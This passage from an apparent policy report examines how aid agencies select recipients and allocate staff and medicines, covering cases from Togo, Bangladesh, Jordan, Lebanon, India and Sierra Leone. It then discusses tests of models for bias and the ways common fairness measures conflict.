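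These figures also leave out people without phones, because the re-analysis included only households that gave a phone number matching the operators' records. If 15% of the poorest households had no phone and the method reached half of the rest, it would reach 42.5% of the poorest, and the true exclusion error would be 57.5%. A programme that takes applications by phone can't find families without phones in its own data, because they never applied.

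### Phones, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

Aiken and colleagues tested whether neighbours could choose recipients better than a model, which the Togo study had not done. They worked in Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees, where GiveDirectly gave one-off transfers of about $300 to 22,000 households in 2023. The researchers took a census of 106,000 households, surveyed the consumption of 5,006 and, with permission from the regulator and the households, obtained phone records from all four operators. In 180 neighbourhoods, they also held meetings where 12 to 25 residents agreed on which households were worst off.

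The table shows how well each method found the poorest 21% of surveyed households. Each method picked 21% of those surveyed, so its exclusion and inclusion errors are equal.

| Method | Exclusion error |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 58% |
| Phone records | 68% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 69% |
| Community meeting | 74% |
| Lottery | 79% |

The proxy means test did best by a wide margin, though it still missed almost half of the poorest. Adding phone records or community rankings to it did not make it more accurate. It was tested under ideal conditions, with a new local survey, 45 traits, and households that had no reason to hide what they owned. A formula in regular use soon loses these advantages.

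The poor result for the meetings partly reflects what the researchers measured. They asked residents which households had the lowest "socio-economic status", then judged the answers by how much households consumed. Residents were more likely than the formula to pick widows and widowers, whom they may consider needy even if they consume as much as others. But residents' choices also poorly matched households' own views of how well off they were, so a different idea of poverty doesn't fully explain the result.

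Leaving out people without phones made little difference here, because they made up only 4% of surveyed households and were no poorer than the rest on average. An agency could not assume the same in a place where fewer people own phones.

In October 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,100 households in villages that had experienced both methods. People were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone process, even though the community process had given out only about $9 per recipient. The comparison is rough, because the community payments were more recent and people had received almost no explanation of the phone method. Few respondents understood how either programme had selected people.

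### When cheaper screening is worth the errors

Visiting households for a proxy means test uses money that could go to recipients. Aiken and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a $5 million programme in Bangladesh that screened 100,000 households. The proxy means test would cost $177,900 and leave $229 for each recipient, while using phone records would cost $46,600 and leave $236. The extra $7 did not make up for the additional errors in selecting households by phone records. Under a formula that values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer household, phone records achieved 45.1% of the benefit of perfect selection, compared with 58.5% for the proxy means test.

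In Togo the result reversed, with 68.1% for phone records and 65.7% for the proxy means test. Phone records were more accurate there, and the programme had only about $24 for each household it screened, against $50 in Bangladesh. The researchers put the cost of a proxy means test in Togo at $4 per household, but their total of $311,650 implies $1.25. At $4, the total would be about $881,000, and phone records would lead by more.

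They conclude that phone records are worth considering when a programme has less than roughly $10 to $50 per household screened. They estimate that phone records would clearly be the better choice for the national cash budgets of 10 of 95 countries, and the proxy means test for 66. For the other 19, the better choice depends on whether conditions are more like those in Togo or in Bangladesh.

### Jordan's formula and the World Bank

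Jordan uses a proxy means test on a much larger scale. Its National Aid Fund launched a cash programme called Takaful in May 2019 and merged it with an older one in 2022 to form the Unified Cash Transfer programme. That year more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes the World Bank's involvement. In 2018 and 2019, the Bank approved $2 billion in loans to support economic reforms that included removing fuel subsidies and raising the sales tax. It set aside $200 million of this for social assistance to soften their effects. It had already financed the National Unified Registry, which links government databases, and it later led a $1 billion pandemic package that expanded Takaful. According to Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, the Bank also helped develop the formula, using a household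 survey from 2017–18.

When a household applies, the registry fills in most of the form from official records. The fund then rejects any household that meets at least one of eleven criteria, such as owning two vehicles, owning a vehicle no more than five years old, owning a business with capital of 3,000 dinars ($4,231), employing a maid, or having a head who belongs to a professional union.

For the remaining households, the formula estimates income. The fund compares this estimate with the income the household reported, takes the higher figure and divides it by the number of people. It then ranks households by the result. The cut-off was supposed to be 123 dinars per person per month, but the fund lowered it to 119.2 (about $168), partly because it was short of money, so a household at 121 dinars no longer qualified.

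Janz and Nimeh, who worked with the fund's cooperation, published 44 weights, four of which concern cars. If the weights apply to the logarithm of income, as their size suggests, owning one ten-year-old car raises a household's estimated income by 55%, and a 20-year-old car raises it by 29%. An estimate of 100 dinars per person would rise to 129 with the 20-year-old car, putting the household above the cut-off. A 40-year-old car probably adds between 4 and 22%, a wide range because the published weights are rounded.

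The fund told Human Rights Watch that a household headed by a woman would be more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man. This is hard to reconcile with the published formula, in which a female head, whatever her marital status, raises a household's estimated income and so makes it less likely to qualify. Other weights raise the estimate for households with more working-age men, which can cancel this out, but an applicant could not have worked out the net effect from the fund's description.

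### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between 2021 and 2023, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, Mariam blamed her family's car for the loss of their payments in 2022. The family used the car to carry water and sometimes could not afford diesel. Another villager, who owned a 40-year-old car, had been turned down. A local activist said six or seven of his neighbours' cars were registered in his name so that the neighbours could apply.

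Applicants also said the application form rejected anyone whose expenses were higher than their income. Abdelhameed, who earned 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop, had expenses of about 460 and covered the gap with help from siblings abroad. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses to get the form accepted. Overstating income is risky because the fund uses the reported figure if it is higher than the fund's estimate. Janz and Nimeh's data suggest that this rule affects many families. They removed households ranked on reported income from their sample, and these made up about one in eight of the households remaining just before that step.

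The citizenship rule has the largest effect on a single family. The fund counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their nationality to a foreign husband or their children. Human Rights Watch gives the example of "Fatima", who had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars. That is 50 dinars for each of the six family members, far below the cut-off. But the fund treated her as a household of one, with an income of 300 dinars per person. It rejected her three times after a temporary scheme that had included such families ended. A more accurate formula would not help her, because the mistake is in the rule it applies.

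Human Rights Watch also objected to counting water and electricity use as signs of wealth, because poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. It recommended that Jordan replace the formula with benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, or less than 1% of national income, rising to slightly more than 2% of national income by 2035. Janz and Nimeh put the fund's 2023 budget at 240 million dinars. Universal benefits would have reached Fatima only if the government had also dropped its citizenship rule, and some of the money would go to families that aren't poor.

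The interviews show how the rules could go wrong, but they can't show how often this happened because the people interviewed were not a random sample. Most of those who blamed a car or a shop were guessing, because the fund had not told them the reason. The weights published two years later support their suspicion about cars in general but can't confirm it for any one family.

### The replies, and changes since

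The fund replied that only a car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars of capital is enough by itself to exclude a household, and that a quarter of recipients own cars. It said expenses could exceed income by up to about 20%, a limit it had introduced because many applicants declared high expenses and no income. It refused to publish its weights, calling them internal and "constantly changing". The later list of eleven filters indicates that its answer about exclusions was incomplete or soon went out of date.

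The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. It said that 99.7% of the money in its pandemic project went to recipients. It also said that technology could not replace contact between institutions and people. The Bank was reviewing the formula with the fund and expected to release the results in July 2023.

By the summer of 2024, the fund was revising the formula with newer survey data. Janz and Nimeh recommended that the fund stop using the higher of two incomes and use fewer extra filters. They also found that the fund visits eligible households to verify their details but often doesn't visit those far from qualifying, so it is unlikely to find families that the formula wrongly passed over. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues' rule would instead send visitors to households on both sides of the cut-off.

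Janz and Nimeh also measured the programme's effects by comparing households just above and below the cut-off. After two years, recipients' children were more likely to be in school, but recipients were 7.6 percentage points less likely to own a car. Families may have avoided buying cars to keep their aid, though the researchers could not test this. The difference was also no longer significant when they started from corrected data. The activist in Burbaita suggests that some families may instead have registered their cars in a neighbour's name. In the registry, this would look the same as selling the car.

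The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) reports that the government approved using the registry for five more services besides cash aid, including health insurance and help with energy costs. An outdated car record could therefore make a family lose several kinds of support at once. A new social registry was due by the end of 2025, but Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* gives a revised date of June 2026. The article also says the Bank has paid out $111 million of a new $400 million programme and that work has begun on transitional arrangements for complaints.

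Coverage has grown. Zawya's *Jordan*, a report on the fund's figures for 2025, says monthly payments reached 248,912 households, about 13.5% of the population, and that staff surveyed 36,866 households in the field. The fund says it fully addressed all complaints, but this doesn't show how many complainants were right.

### Scoring refugees in Lebanon

Refugees usually have even less say over such a formula than citizens do. In Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP have used one to choose which Syrian families receive cash and food aid. Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid Using Administrative Data*. They used a sample survey of spending to estimate how much weight to give traits already in the agencies' records, such as the age and education of family members. The agencies could then score every registered family without visiting it.

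In the researchers' tests, the formula predicted spending from registration records about as accurately as an ordinary proxy means test, which needs a questionnaire from every household. They repeated the test on a random sample surveyed after they had finalized the formula, which guards against a flattering result better than testing on old data. The tests measured only how well the formula predicts spending, not whether a particular family's registration records are up to date. For example, the family's main earner may have fallen ill since registering.

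CAMEALEON, a charity-led research network that monitored the cash programme, found that many refugees did not understand why they had been selected or dropped. A family might know that a neighbour in similar conditions received money, without being able to see either household's score.

Budget cuts made this harder to explain. UNHCR and WFP planned to give cash to about a third fewer families in 2024 than in 2023 because their funding had fallen. Helping fewer families means lowering the cut-off score. In the invented example, the family that scores 45 qualifies when the cut-off is 50 but loses its aid when the cut-off falls to 44, even if its circumstances haven't changed. The family may reasonably think that someone has made a mistake. The agency can truthfully answer that the formula worked as designed, but the family needs to know that the agency had less money to give.

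### Comparing the methods

The table brings together the evidence on the four methods. The accuracy figures come from Bangladesh and Togo, and other places may differ.

| Method | Exclusion error | Cost of screening | Speed | Consent | Explaining a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% in Bangladesh, 37% in Togo | $1.25 per household in Bangladesh; $4 is typical | Slow with visits, fast with a good registry | Families answer questions, but refusing usually means no aid | Possible if the agency publishes the weights |
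| Phone records | 68% and 50% | Almost nothing per extra household after training | Fast once operators provide records | Families must allow use of private records | Very difficult |
| Community meeting | 74% in Bangladesh | $2.33 per household | One meeting per neighbourhood | Neighbours discuss a family in public | Easy to describe, harder to justify |
| Ranking areas | 76% and 52% | Low | Fast | Nobody asks the residents | Easy to show on a map |

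The costs exclude residents' time. If that time were valued at local wages, community meetings would cost 94% more for the households that attend, and proxy means tests about 9% more.

Consent is weaker when refusing reduces a person's chance of getting aid. In Bangladesh, people could refuse to share their phone records with the researchers, but anyone who refused was placed at the bottom of the simulated ranking. Jordan's fund asks applicants for permission to check their records, but it can't assess those who refuse. Human Rights Watch doubts that such consent means much when the applicant needs the money.

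Only some of these results come from programmes that paid people. Togo and Bangladesh used phone records to choose whom to pay, and Jordan and Lebanon pay families by formula. The comparisons of accuracy are mostly simulations on real data, in which researchers work out whom each method would have picked. The estimates of overall benefit are also simulations, and they depend on how much more the researchers value a dollar given to a poorer family.

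Field experiments have compared formulas with community selection by randomly assigning villages to one or the other. Aiken and colleagues cite one in Indonesia, where people were more satisfied with community selection, and one in Niger, where people were more likely to see the formula as legitimate. An agency therefore can't assume which method people will trust more without asking them.

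## Assigning staff and supplies

Unlike dollars, health workers aren't always interchangeable. Suppose an agency has a midwife and a general nurse, and two clinics with one vacancy each. At the northern clinic, the midwife would treat 50 patients a week and the nurse 45. At the southern clinic, where most patients come to give birth, the midwife would treat 40 and the nurse 10. The two clinics would treat a total of 85 patients a week if the midwife went south and the nurse north, but only 60 if the midwife went north, where she would treat the most patients herself.

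The better plan works only if she agrees to it. She may have small children at home, may not speak the local language, or may belong to a group that isn't safe on the southern road. A ranking of clinics by need doesn't include this information.

Each assignment also changes what the agency can do later. If the midwife burns out in the south and resigns, the agency cannot assign her next year. Vaccines sent to the wrong warehouse may expire before anyone can move them.

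Two field trials used models for parts of this task. One model scheduled health workers' phone calls in India and the other divided medicines among clinics in Sierra Leone, but neither assigned staff to locations.

### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN is an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews a five-year project that helped the charity's health workers decide which of these women to phone. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out of the programme within three months. A health worker can call a woman to encourage her to keep listening or to sort out a practical problem, but staff can make only a few hundred of these calls a week.

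Staff need more than a prediction of who will stop listening to decide which women to call. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that such predictions often flag more women than staff can reach. A prediction of risk also doesn't show whether a call would help. Need and benefit again differ, with the added complication that staff must choose again every week.

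The researchers therefore used a model called a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler with a few coins must choose which arms to pull. The arms are "restless" because they change even when nobody pulls them, just as a woman may stop or resume listening without a call.

Each week, a woman is classed as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. The charity can either call her or not. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on her current state and on whether she is called, which gives four probabilities. An engaged week counts as 1 and any other week as 0, and the aim is the highest total over time with at most K calls a week.

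### How the Whittle index ranks people

Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once would take far too much computation. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each person separately. Imagine that the charity received a small reward, λ, each week it left a particular woman uncalled. If λ is tiny, it should still call her when a call would help. If λ is large, it should leave her alone and take the reward. Her Whittle index is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good:

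W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is a woman's current state, and Q is the total future reward the charity can expect if it takes a given action now and the best actions afterwards. Each week, staff call the K women with the highest indices.

The table shows three invented women, none of whom are engaged. Suppose that calls have no effect on women who are already engaged, and that later weeks count as much as next week.

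| Woman | Engaged next week, no call | Engaged next week, with a call | Stays engaged from one week to the next | Weeks gained per return | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 10% | 85% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Bina | 10% | 40% | 90% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Chitra | 60% | 95% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.44 |

Asha is at the highest risk, but a call raises her chance of listening by only 5 percentage points. Chitra's chance rises the most, by 35 points, but she would probably have come back soon anyway, so the call gains little after the first week. Bina seldom returns without help, but tends to stay once she is back.

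In this simple case, the index is (c − q)/(1 − r + q), where q is a woman's chance of returning without a call, c is her chance of returning with one, and r is her chance of staying engaged. For Bina, that is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5 extra weeks of listening from one call. Staff with time for only one call should therefore phone her.

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated groups that mixed women like Bina with women like Chitra. A method that looked only one week ahead could do worse than choosing at random, while the Whittle index did well in every mix.

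A woman with a low index may still need help. Asha may share a phone with her husband or have changed her number, and a home visit might work where a call would not. But the model can only assign calls, so it would keep skipping her. As a partial remedy, any woman can ring ARMMAN and hang up to request a call back, but this doesn't help a woman who has lost her phone.

The effect of a call is the most important number to estimate, and the hardest. Mate and colleagues had past records for 4,238 women, few of whom had received calls. They sorted the women into 40 groups by how their listening changed without calls, then pooled each group's data to estimate the effect of a call. A second model assigned newly enrolled women to these groups using details such as age, education and income. Some groups still had no usable data on calls, so the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. The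 method does need little computation, since 40 groups and two states require only 80 index values, which a charity can calculate in advance.

### The 2021 trial and its sequels

The first field trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks, and its results appeared in a conference volume in 2022. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of almost equal size. In one group, staff called an average of 225 women a week, chosen using the Whittle index. In another, they called the same number in order of enrolment. Women in the third group got calls from ARMMAN only if they requested them.

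The researchers counted how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, and added up the weekly counts. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. Calling by enrolment date reduced it by 101, or 5%, which could easily have been chance. Calling by the index reduced it by 622, or 32% (p = 0.044).

An agency choosing between a model and a simple list needs the comparison between the two groups that got calls, not the better-known last figure. The index did 28% better in that comparison, with a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues call this significant at the 10% level, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The gain per call was also modest. Staff made about 1,575 calls under the index, so each one produced roughly 0.4 extra weeks in which a woman listened to half a minute of a message.

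*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system produced no significant benefit in two further tests in 2022, one among 44,000 women in January and the other among 15,000 in May. On average, the model predicted women's behaviour better in May than in the successful 2021 trial, yet the results were worse.

Their explanation is that most prediction errors don't affect who gets a call. If staff can call 175 women, a mistake near the top of the list wastes a call, but one near the bottom is harmless. They propose judging the model by how well it orders the women at the top. This measure explained the results better, but more than 80% of the women never received a call, so the "true" order it uses is partly an estimate too.

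The researchers then switched to decision-focused learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its call list would have performed on past records, instead of how closely it predicts each woman's behaviour. They tested this on 9,000 women in three equal groups. One group got no calls, and the other two each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, one using the new method and one using the old. The new method reduced the drop in engagement by 31% compared with no calls, and the old one by 10%. Verma and colleagues' 2026 review gives no significance test for the difference between the methods. It also omits the two disappointing tests from its account of the field studies, although it cites the paper that reports them.

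ARMMAN used the system in its regular work from April 2022, and according to the review, it benefited more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025. That figure counts the women the programme served, not those who changed their behaviour because of the model.

### From listening to health

Listening to a message is useful only if it changes what a woman knows or does. A later study randomly assigned 34,453 women to a group that could receive calls or to a control group. In the control group, the researchers recorded whom the model would have picked but did not call them. Three months after the women's due dates, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in surveyed 1,554 of them.

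| Answer | Picked but not called | Picked and called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gave the "correct" birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The review describes all three differences as significant, but the one for iron does not meet the 5% standard. The survey covered several health topics, and these were the questions that showed an improvement. The more questions a survey includes, the more likely some are to improve by chance. The birth-weight result is hard to interpret because the scoring accepted only answers of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms. A mother who correctly remembered that her baby weighed 2.2 kilograms would have been marked wrong, yet the review treats the result as a sign that mothers were keeping track of their babies' health.

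The calcium result is encouraging because it covers something women say they do, not just whether they listen. However, the model had picked the women in both survey groups, so the study can show that calls help such women but not that the model picks better than a list in order of enrolment. The 2021 trial remains the main evidence on that question.

### Sharing out medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free care to pregnant women and children under five, relying largely on medicines donated by international organisations. Its National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them once a quarter. Officials there estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, and some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use. The agency divided supplies with a spreadsheet tool that didn't account for seasonal demand, and district pharmacists often changed the results by hand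 because they didn't trust them.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues built a replacement with the agency and tested it across the country, as described in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (*Nature*, 2026). An earlier American-funded project to digitise the supply chain had reached only about 8% of facilities in five years, so the researchers designed the new tool to work with existing data and routines.

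The tool predicts how much of each product every clinic will need, then divides the available stock to minimise unmet demand. If a clinic needs d packets, holds s and receives a, its unmet demand is d − s − a, or zero if that is negative. For most combinations of clinic and product, the researchers had at most 37 months of records, too few to forecast each combination separately. They trained one model for medicines and another for equipment, each on records from all clinics, so that forecasts for a clinic with poor records could use patterns from other clinics.

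Poor records can also distort forecasts. When a clinic runs out of a drug, recorded use falls, so a model could underestimate demand and the clinic could receive even less next time. Clinics with few staff also report less often. For places with little data, Chung and colleagues therefore adjusted the forecast towards a simpler estimate based on the nearby population, which they calculated from census and satellite data.

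Chung and colleagues also trained the model for the decision it had to support. Suppose one clinic holds 300 packets and will need 100, while another holds 20 and will also need 100. If the model forecasts 140 for the first, no harm follows because the clinic already has enough. If it forecasts 60 for the second, the tool sends only 40 packets, leaving the clinic 40 short for its patients. Both forecasts are wrong by 40, so ordinary training treats them as equally bad. The team first trained a model in the ordinary way and used it to find which clinics would probably run short. They then trained it again, giving more weight to those clinics' records.

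This last step added less than the method's name suggests. In a test on past data with tight supplies, the finished tool left 5% less demand unmet than the same model with ordinary training. It left 27% less unmet than a rule that divides medicines by the number of women and children in each area, and 98% less than the spreadsheet. For every packet of demand the tool left unmet, the population rule would leave about 1.4 and the spreadsheet 50, so the population rule alone would have removed about 97% of the spreadsheet's shortfall. The exact figures are doubtful because the test treated recorded use as true demand. But the field trial compared the tool only with the agency's existing procedure, so it can't show how much of the gain the population rule would have achieved.

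### What happened to consumption

In the second quarter of 2023, the agency used the tool in five of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. The other 11 kept the old procedure until the next quarter, when the government extended the tool nationwide. The researchers could not observe patients whom clinics turned away, so they measured how much medicine patients received. This is a fair substitute as long as clinics don't hand out medicine that nobody needs, and checks found no sign that they did.

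To estimate the effect, the researchers weighted clinics in the 11 comparison districts so that their past consumption followed the same trend as at clinics using the tool. They then compared how consumption changed in the two groups. Consumption of the allocated products rose by 19% more where the agency used the tool. Other methods of analysis gave increases of 15% to 27%. The paper reports the main result as significant at the 1% level in its text but at the 5% level in its table, and the published standard error supports the 5% level.

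The gain was 36% at hospitals and larger health centres, but only 10% at small health posts, which was not statistically significant. Clinics that had run out of something before the trial gained 32%. The tool did not significantly reduce the number of stockouts. Chung and colleagues had deliberately not aimed for that, because a tool that only minimised stockouts could send nothing to a few busy hospitals and keep every small clinic full.

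Favouring larger facilities was a policy choice. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether to prioritise rural clinics or larger facilities, until field visits showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed. Medicine sent to a closed clinic does no good, but the clinic may be closed because it lacks staff or supplies, and a tool that allocates supplies by past consumption could help keep it closed.

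The result is the strongest field evidence in this area, but it has limits. The analysis covers 1,058 facilities, but the lottery was among only 16 districts, so a local event in one or two of them could have affected the outcome. The government also set the amounts for the comparison districts first and gave the other five what remained, so the comparison is fair only if the remainder was a normal share. The study's data files (2026) are public, so outside researchers can rerun the analysis, a check that few allocation tools have had.

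Planners could override the tool but rarely did. In Tonkolili district, the pharmacists' allocations matched its recommendations exactly, and in Pujehun, where they differed most, the average difference was 11%. Chung and colleagues attribute most of the differences to logistical and communication problems. The close agreement might mean that pharmacists found the recommendations sensible, or that they had no time or grounds to question them.

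Local officials had worried that the tool would take their jobs or leave them responsible if something went wrong, Chung told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Under the final design, they keep their jobs and make the final decisions, so they are also responsible for the tool's mistakes. They are more likely to find these mistakes than a village committee checking a list of families, because a clinic that receives too little malaria medicine can count the boxes and complain.

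The government now owns the tool and uses it for more than 70 products. The server costs $30 a month, which doesn't include the years of research and weeks of training that made the tool usable. The tool can't prevent delivery delays or medicine shortages. Concern's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes how bad roads, heavy rain and poor coordination still delay deliveries. In the last quarter of 2023, the government made no allocation because donors had not supplied enough medicine.

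### Hiring and posting aid workers

There is little evidence on using models to deploy aid workers. Most documented uses are in recruitment and have not been tested in trials like those in India and Sierra Leone. Root (2025) reported for the news outlet Devex that organisations in the development sector use AI to write job descriptions, screen résumés and conduct interviews. Applicants have the same tools, and a World Health Organization spokesperson told her that this had at times made it harder to assess candidates fairly.

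The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines management across the UN system, covered 28 organisations in its *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026). It found slow, bureaucratic hiring, computer systems that can't exchange data, and too little transparency. The inspectors think AI could improve recruitment if people oversee it and auditors can check it, and they recommend developing guidance on its use. The review supports careful experiments with AI, but it isn't evidence that AI chooses better staff.

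An internal audit by WFP (2025) found that the agency took an average of 226 days to hire an international employee, against a benchmark of 120. Recruiters still read and ranked applications by hand. The agency agreed to study by June 2026 whether AI could screen applicants, write assessments and suggest interview questions.

Faster screening would remove only a small part of the delay. In the audit's breakdown of international hiring, the two screening stages took about 30 days in total, so a tool that did this work instantly would still leave the average at almost 200 days. Advertising the post took 56 days, and much of the other delay came from managers who were slow to prepare assessments or hold interviews.

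WFP also has little data with which to build or test such a tool. The auditors could analyse only half of the 38 recruitment measures they had planned to use, and they could not get a reliable count of completed recruitments from the manual tracker. International appointments fell from 458 in 2022 to 108 in 2024, which leaves few recent examples to learn from. The recruitment team, which would have to check the tool's work, shrank from 38 people in 2023 to 12 in 2025.

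### When staff are the ones being scored

A model trained on past hiring will learn whom the organisation used to choose. If 320 of an agency's last 400 international appointments went to people who had already worked abroad for the UN, the model will score that kind of career highly. A Somali doctor who has run a hospital in Baidoa for ten years, and who knows the language, the roads and the local authorities, may score lower than a foreign doctor with two short postings. Removing nationality from the data wouldn't fix this, because foreign postings and degrees would still correlate with it.

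The agency could train the model on how well people did their jobs instead of on who was hired. But it has performance records only for the people it hired, so the model would learn little about the local candidates it turned away. CERF's grant model has the same gap for emergencies that never received a grant.

Security data can distort postings in another way. Suppose a doctor could reach 10,000 patients in district A, which has a danger score of 8, or 4,000 in district B, which has a score of 1. If the tool subtracts 1,000 patients for each point of danger, A scores 2,000 and B scores 3,000, so the doctor goes to B. If it subtracts 500, A scores 6,000 and B scores 3,500, so the doctor goes to A. The size of the penalty determines whether the worse-served district gets a doctor, and setting it means judging how much risk a person should bear for others. A planner shouldn't hide that judgement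 in a formula. It would be safer for security staff to rule out postings that are too dangerous, and for doctors to say which of the rest they would accept, before the tool ranks them.

The danger scores may also be wrong. After an agency withdraws from a district, it has nobody there to report that the road has become safe, so an old score can keep staff away for years. If the tool counts only risks to the agency's own employees, handing the work to a local charity will appear to remove the danger, even though the charity's staff now face it with less protection.

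Staff and applicants may find such errors hard to challenge. Someone on an emergency roster who never gets a call can't tell whether a tool scored her low or no suitable post came up. A worker on a three-month contract may not want to dispute a posting with the people who decide whether to renew that contract. Human selection can be just as opaque. WFP's auditors found that pass marks for technical assessments were sometimes changed afterwards with no recorded reason. A tool that recorded every score, along with who changed it and why, would give a rejected candidate more evidence for a complaint, but only if the agency let her see the record.

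## Testing a model for bias and checking that it still works

A tool is biased when its errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. A family missing from a list knows only its own case, so it can't tell whether the tool keeps failing similar families. Finding that out requires comparing results across groups, and usually only the agency that runs the tool has the data to do so. The bias can start before anyone builds a model, when assessors count people in need.

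### Who gets counted

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households in need. District A lies along a paved road, and assessors count 900 of these households. District B is in the hills near the fighting, and assessors count only 500. An agency with 1,000 transfers divides them in proportion to the counts, so A gets 64% and B gets 36%, although need is the same in both.

The agency also uses the counts to place its staff. Seven assessors worked in each district the first time, and the agency now sends nine of the 14 to A and five to B. If a district's count rises or falls by 40 households for each assessor it gains or loses, the next count is 980 in A and 420 in B, and A's share of the transfers rises to 70%. In the third round, A gets ten assessors and B gets four. They find all 1,000 households in A but only 380 in B, so A's share rises above 72%. The same loop can occur in any model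 that learns from past aid, such as the one CERF uses to suggest grant sizes.

The agency's own records would look fair throughout. Suppose every transfer in the first round goes to a household in need. District A gets 643 transfers for its 900 counted households and district B gets 357 for its 500, so exclusion error appears to be 29% in both. Among all households in need, it is 36% in A and 64% in B. In *Responsible AI in Humanitarian Delivery*, a blog post for the aid contractor DAI, Madigan warns that allocation algorithms could entrench exclusion in this way "without raising any internal flags".

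A second count can help estimate how many households the first one missed. Suppose a separate team visits randomly chosen settlements in B and finds 80 households in need, of which only 40 are on the first list. The first count of 500 probably reached about half of those in need, so the true number is near 500 ÷ 0.5, or 1,000. The method works only if the two teams tend to miss different households. If both teams avoid the same mined road, the estimate will still be too low.

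### What the model treats as need

Even a complete count, such as a census, can measure the wrong thing. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used phone records and satellite data to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions by poverty. They measured poverty with an index of housing and possessions from the 2012 census. In areas held back for testing, the best model found 83% of the divisions in the poorest quarter by that index.

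The index measures possessions, which are not the same as consumption. When the researchers compared it with official estimates of consumption poverty for larger divisions, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore miss the other eight. Every division that the index labelled as poor for training was rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

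A model's inputs can also introduce bias. The Sri Lankan model uses a map of ethnic groups, and Algama and colleagues say that such a feature needs a clear justification and an audit for discrimination. Removing the map would not rule out discrimination, because rainfall and distance to roads may also indicate where a minority lives. Similarly, household size and the number of working-age men can indicate the sex of the household head.

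Leaving out a trait such as displacement can make a tool less fair. If displaced families rent cement rooms in town, a formula that counts cement walls as wealth will rate them as better off than they are. A statistician could correct this if the data showed who was displaced. An agency needs some record of group membership to test for bias, whether or not the model uses it. In a war, a list of people's ethnicity can be dangerous, so a team may have to ask about ethnicity only in an anonymous sample survey, or compare home districts instead.

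### Three tests of fairness

One test for bias compares exclusion error between groups. A second, calibration by group, checks whether a score means the same thing for each group. If a tool gives each of 100 displaced families and 100 local families an 80% chance of being in need, about 80 families in each group should turn out to be in need. A third test, equal selection rates, requires the same share of each group to receive aid.

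Suppose a town has 1,000 displaced households, 500 of which need aid, and 1,000 local households, 320 of which need aid. A tool estimates each household's chance of needing aid as either 80% or 20%, and these estimates are accurate for both groups. It gives the higher score to 500 displaced households and 200 local ones. The agency has 700 transfers to give, and the table shows three ways to allocate them.

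| Rule | Transfers to displaced and local households | Households in need reached | Exclusion error, displaced | Exclusion error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 500 and 200 | 560 | 20% | 50% |
| Equal exclusion error | 365 and 335 | 479 | 42% | 42% |
| Equal selection rates | 350 and 350 | 470 | 44% | 41% |

Under the first rule, a local household in need is two and a half times as likely to miss out as a displaced one, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. Half of the local households in need have the low score, which doesn't distinguish them from 640 others that don't need help. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach the top of a ranking.

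The agency can equalise exclusion error by moving 135 transfers from high-scoring displaced households to low-scoring local ones. But these displaced households each have an 80% chance of being in need and the local ones only 20%, so 81 fewer households in need would get aid. The loss would be slightly larger if the agency equalised selection rates instead.

### Why the tests conflict

Two mathematical results show that such conflicts arise more generally. Both followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an American defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

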